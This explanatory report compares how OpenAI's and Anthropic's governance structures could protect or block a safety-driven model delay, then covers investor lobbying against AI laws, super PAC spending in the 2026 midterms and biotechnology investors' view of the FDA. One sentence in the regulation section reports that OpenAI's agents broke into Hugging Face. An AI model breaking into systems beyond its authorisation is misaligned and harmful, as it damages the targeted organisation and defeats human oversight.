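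### Who could stop a six-month delay

The table shows what each group could do if the board of either company voted to hold back a profitable model for six months because of worrying test results.

| Who objects | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders | Cannot choose the directors, but can refuse new money | Cannot outvote the founders, but can sell their shares |
| Investors that supply computers | Microsoft can offer jobs to staff or harder terms later | Amazon and Google can offer harder terms later |
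| Founders and senior managers | Can threaten to leave and take staff with them | Can do the same, or try to overrule the trust with employees' support |
| The body above the board | The Foundation can replace the directors | The trust can replace a majority of them |

Public shareholders have the weakest position at Anthropic. By the earlier estimate, the delay would cost the company $11 billion to $28 billion, or 0.7% to 1.9% of its $1.5 trillion valuation at listing. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, claiming that the directors had balanced their duties badly, but a documented test result would probably defeat the claim.

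Shareholders might instead claim that Anthropic misled them about its plans. That would be difficult for investors who bought shares after reading the prospectus. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus warns that pursuing the public purpose could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a further warning that some decisions may conflict with investors' long-term financial interests.

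Amazon and Google could do little immediately either. Anthropic must pay them for computing capacity whether or not it releases the model, and its cash would cover those bills for six months. The two companies would have more influence when Anthropic next needed capacity.

The founders could stop the delay more easily than any investor could. Dario Amodei runs the company and his sister chairs its board, so they strongly influence what the other directors learn about the model. The founders cannot use their special share to remove the trust's directors, but if the board still insisted on the delay, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, or threaten to resign.

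OpenAI's directors would have a stronger legal defence, since they are not allowed to consider shareholders' returns when deciding a safety question. Its investors would have more practical influence, because OpenAI was still trying to raise at least $30 billion in autumn 2026, and shareholders who could not vote against the delay could decline to join the funding round.

OpenAI nevertheless shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September, while it was trying to raise money. Altman and the board appear to have agreed to this. When they were opposed in November 2023, the investors and staff sided with Altman. A delay is therefore probably safe from investors at either company if the chief executive supports it, and much less safe if he doesn't.

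### Protection from founders

A structure that protects cautious founders from investors also protects reckless ones. Anthropic's Class F share does not require the founders to use it for safety. Public shareholders could not stop them from delaying a model or from rushing one to market.

Limiting investors' influence can backfire when investors want more caution than the founder does, as some did at Meta. For years the company resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and Mark Zuckerberg's control of a majority of the votes made it easier to ignore them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over the issue.

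Anthropic spreads control over seven people, so no single founder can act alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objects that a majority of four is still very few people. The seven have also worked together for years, hold almost identical stakes and run much of the company, so they may make the same mistakes. Their pledges to give money away somewhat reduce their personal interest in the share price, but a founder who hopes to do a great deal of good with the money may still hate to see it shrink. If a founder holds $18 billion of stock and plans to give away four fifths of it, a 10% fall costs the founder about $360 million and the charities about $1.4 billion.

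The trust is the part of Anthropic's structure that could restrain the founders, but it works slowly. If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they could not halt the release themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee could. They would have to persuade their directors to vote against it or replace them with people who would, and the model might be on sale before the new directors had read the test results.

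OpenAI's formal structure offers better protection against its own managers, while Anthropic's offers better protection against investors who want more profit. How well either works in practice depends on the people involved. OpenAI's committee belongs to a foundation, and Altman sat on the foundation's board when the arrangement began. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company and normally choose their own successors.

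Anthropic could strengthen the trust by letting it delay a model's release for, say, 60 days while the company's directors examined the evidence. It could also publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could see who can overrule the trustees. Trustees without much technical knowledge might delay a harmless model, and Anthropic would lose some sales, but a mistaken release could harm people who had no say in it.

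### Whether only profit-seekers can stay at the frontier

Some critics think the details of these unusual structures hardly matter, because the structures will last only until they first cost investors substantial money. They argue that a frontier AI company needs so much computing power that only large technology companies and investors can pay for it, and that those investors would not spend billions on a model that a board might shelve for the good of humanity while a competitor released a similar one. In the critics' view, a company that refused to put profit first would lose its funding, fall behind and become irrelevant.

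OpenAI's history supports much of this. In 2019, 2023 and 2025, it gave up part of an arrangement that limited investors' returns.

However, the attorneys general stopped OpenAI from ending the charity's control, as its first plan would have done. SoftBank still completed its investment in December 2025, so investors seem to have cared more about removing the limit on their profits than about choosing the directors.

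Anthropic's listing is harder to reconcile with the argument. The company told buyers that they would never outvote the founders and that it might sacrifice returns for its mission, yet it raised more money than any previous listing. Venture firms had already been giving up control to founders for years. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten similar stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

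Founders of the most promising companies can demand special shares because investors are so eager to buy, so those returns don't prove that founder control makes companies more valuable. But the figures show that investors will accept little control if they expect a large enough profit. Anthropic's buyers may have ignored the mission because they didn't expect it to cost them much.

The argument is more convincing for long delays than for short ones. A six-month delay that lowers Anthropic's value by less than 2% could easily matter less to investors than their other reasons for buying or avoiding its shares. A two-year delay that let rivals take half of its future profits might cut the company's value by $750 billion at the listing price. A board could still choose such a delay, but the company would then have trouble paying for its next model. Competition for money therefore leaves a company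 some room for caution, and more when it is ahead of its rivals and has cash in the bank.

Defenders of founder control reply that founders have used that freedom. Anthropic held back Mythos, gave up its Pentagon contract and postponed the training of its next model. An investor who looked only at the next year's revenue would probably have opposed all three decisions.

But the founders' special share cannot explain any of these three choices, because Anthropic issued it after making them, just before the listing. When it made them, the founders held two board seats, investors held one, and the trust could fill the rest. The founders' influence came from running the company and from investors' lack of votes. The share will protect similar choices in future if the founders still want to make them.

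Founders with secure control don't always choose caution, as the weakened safety promises at Meta and Google show. Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI when they left OpenAI, and their control allowed them to act on that worry. The same control would not have made unconcerned founders worry about AI.

The critics' case would be much stronger if Anthropic fell behind, could not find investors, and therefore gave up a delay it thought necessary. The founders would still have 50.1% of the votes, but that majority would not let them force anyone to buy new shares.

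## Investors' money in the making of AI and biotechnology law

Investors who can't outvote a company's founders can still try to change the laws the company must obey. A law also affects every company an investor owns, while a board seat gives influence over only one. Venture capitalists have written to legislators, run public campaigns and paid for election advertising. Anthropic has paid for political campaigning too, mostly on the opposite side.

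This spending is easy to count, but it is much harder to show that it worked. A candidate who wins after an investor pays for advertisements might have won anyway. If a governor repeats an investor's argument when vetoing a bill, by contrast, anyone can compare the two texts.

### The campaign against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A later version also covered modified models on which another company had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1.

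Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that managed $42 billion, set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives about the state's AI regulation bill, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed a letter from Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups. The start-ups claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, calls this flatly untrue. At the time, the bill threatened criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, not for failing to foresee misuse.

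Wiener publicly disputed both firms' claims. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. According to Pirate Wires, the firm also argued that the bill was too vague and favored closed models over open-source ones, which anyone can download and modify.

Later that month Wiener narrowed the bill by replacing the criminal penalties with civil ones and limiting the state's power to sue a developer before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for some of these changes, so its influence on the text is easier to show than Andreessen Horowitz's. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

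*A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) credits Andreessen Horowitz with a "winning crusade". But the reasons Newsom gave in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) only partly match the firm's. He too worried about holding back innovation. He also wanted rules based on evidence, as did the House Science Committee Democrats, whose published letter had criticized the bill's focus on "hypothetical risks". His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A law that met this objection could have covered more of the start-ups that venture firms finance.

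Newsom did not mention investors or open-source models, but investors may still have swayed him indirectly. Lovely reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited other members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members when it asked for a veto. This shows that opponents relied on one another's authority, but it does not show which of them persuaded Newsom.

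### The case against early AI laws

Investors have a serious case against these laws, even if AI is as dangerous as Wiener fears.

Compliance can take a far larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose tests, lawyers and reports cost $5 million a year. That would be a quarter of revenue for a start-up that brings in $20 million, but less than a hundredth of a percent for Anthropic at its late-2026 size. If the cost led the start-up to close or sell itself to a large developer, the law would leave fewer companies in control of the technology.

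Exempting small companies does not fully solve this problem, because many of them build products on open-source models that larger companies release for free. The House letter argued that developers would stop releasing such models if they were liable for what others did with them. Exempt start-ups would then lose the models they build on.

If state laws differ, a developer with customers in all fifty states might also have to write fifty reports on the same model, each with its own definitions and deadlines. Investors therefore want one national law.

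Finally, legislators may target the wrong danger or measure it badly. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. Arc Institute trained its biological model Evo 2 without the genomes of human viruses, using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law with that threshold would not cover a similar model trained with the viruses included. A poor measure may be hard to replace once officials and companies have built their procedures around it.

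### Who has to comply

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and used over 10²⁶ operations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
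| RAISE Act, as first passed | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Amended as a condition of the governor's signature |
| RAISE Act, final version | The same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. The start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties of all these laws, so the claim that they crush small companies is weak. The $5 million of compliance work would cost a developer just above the threshold 1% of its revenue. The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties give developers much less reason to stop releasing free models than liability for misuse would.

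The objection about conflicting laws is only partly right so far. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. This difference adds work, but a developer can comply with both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The objection will become stronger if many more states write their own versions.

Some of the dangers are also less hypothetical than they were in 2024. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and New York's law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But Newsom's point that smaller models may be just as dangerous still applies, because California and New York both kept the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

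A revenue threshold also favors venture-backed companies. New York's original bill would have covered a developer that raised $5 billion and spent $1 billion of it on training, even if it had no sales. The final version exempts such a company from the duties for large developers until its revenue passes $500 million.

The tech industry lobbied against New York's bill while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. Legislators saved the 72-hour deadline and a new enforcement office, but gave up a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. These amendments are good evidence that industry lobbying weakened the law, though Hochul also wanted it to resemble California's. They don't show how much of that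 influence came from investors.

### From letters to a super PAC

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political network, Leading the Future, which Fortune (2025) described as a $100 million effort to support AI-friendly politicians and oppose others. Its lead committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its advertising with candidates. The network gives money to one committee that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Meta started its own super PAC, partly to resist state AI laws, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

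A few donors supplied most of Leading the Future's money. Its lead committee received $50.1 million in contributions in 2025, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, and the AI company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, added $25 million in early 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles official filings, puts the network's total at $80.8 million. More than nine tenths of that came from the venture firm, its founders and the Brockmans.

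Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had announced a larger sum, over $140 million. Part of the difference may be promised money that never arrived, since Brockman later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. The network also has a non-profit arm that does not have to name its donors.

Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million is small compared with the firm's assets but not with its managers' share of the profits. Suppose a strict AI law would reduce the value of a $42 billion portfolio by 1%, or $420 million. If the managers keep a fifth of profits, they would lose $84 million and their backers would lose the rest. Spending $50 million would pay off for the managers only if it lowered the chance of such a law by about 60 percentage points. If the law would reduce the portfolio's value by 5%, a drop of about 12 points would be enough.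 So either the managers expect regulation to be very expensive or they also have political reasons for giving.

### Anthropic's money on the other side

Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. Its non-profit arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half came from Anthropic. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC.

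*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition may make little difference, because if Anthropic's $40 million pays for research and public campaigns, the non-profit can spend more of the $40 million from its other donors on candidates.

Anthropic had raised most of its money from investors, so investors indirectly paid for the campaign for regulation too. The company also has a commercial interest in safety laws, because it already publishes much of what California and New York require, while its less careful rivals would have to do more. That interest is a reason to judge Anthropic's arguments as carefully as Andreessen Horowitz's, though it doesn't make the laws bad.

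Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals before the midterm elections. This total includes Anthropic's donations, so not all of the money was given to oppose regulation.

### The November 2026 elections

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the following results for the two networks, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

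| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million that Leading the Future spent on federal candidates. The higher figure probably includes other spending, such as the more than $2 million the group spent on the Florida governor's race.

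Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs went to contested general elections.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June. The attack ads may have hurt him, but Public First spent nearly twice as much, so spending alone can't explain the result.

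The network's next two largest efforts in congressional races failed. It spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat in Illinois. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Graham lost a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrats did well across the country, so her defeat doesn't prove that voters were rejecting AI money. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

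The results also don't show what voters thought of AI laws, since many advertisements were about something else. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

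The spending against Bores may have frightened legislators it did not target. A state senator who saw $8 million go into one primary might drop a bill, and election results would not show it. But two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, so politicians also have reason to fear losing votes if they fail to regulate it. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman withdrew his second gift after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had given $500,000, said he would not donate again.

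Leading the Future still had about $30 million after the election, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators can block a federal safety law. But the network's main goal, a national law that overrides state rules, would ordinarily need 60 votes too. If Congress does nothing, the laws in California and New York remain in force.

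### What biotechnology investors want from regulators

Biotechnology investors have more reason to want a strong regulator, because a drug company can't sell a new drug without FDA approval. Since 1992 drug makers have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has set deadlines for them. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a typical new drug.

Approval also makes a good drug more valuable. Buyers who can't tell good drugs from bad ones will underpay for the good ones, as in the earlier example of unfinished projects. A regulator that reliably rejects bad drugs lets the owner of a good one charge the full price. Buyers would learn very little from FDA approval if the agency approved almost anything.

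In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the approval of mifepristone, an abortion drug. Hundreds of drug company executives and biotechnology investors signed a public letter defending the FDA's authority. They had an obvious interest, since a judge who could overturn one approval could overturn others. Investors still press the FDA to work faster, as venture firms did in 2011 when they complained about approval times. They want quicker and more predictable decisions, but they still want a regulator.

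AI investors gain less from official approval than biotechnology investors do, because customers can try a model before paying for it and developers don't need permission to sell it. AI investors therefore see a safety law mainly as a cost, unless customers begin to demand proof of safety that they can't obtain on their own.

DNA screening resembles AI in that the FDA does not decide who may buy synthetic DNA, and a provider that screens its orders gains no exclusive right to sell anything. Large providers may still support a legal requirement to screen, since it would bind their competitors too. Gammack, the DNA company executive, has argued against leaving biosecurity to voluntary promises.

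The best-known position of a biotechnology trade body is on the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal business with certain Chinese suppliers. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, which represents drug developers, first opposed the Act, then supported it in March 2024. Despite its name, the Act does not deal with escaped pathogens or DNA screening.

Biotechnology investors seem to have taken little public part in the debate over the two DNA screening bills in Congress. Investors in ordinary drug start-ups have little at stake, since screening adds only about a pound to the cost of an average order. Investors in screening software have more to gain, because a law requiring every provider to screen would give their companies a dependable market.
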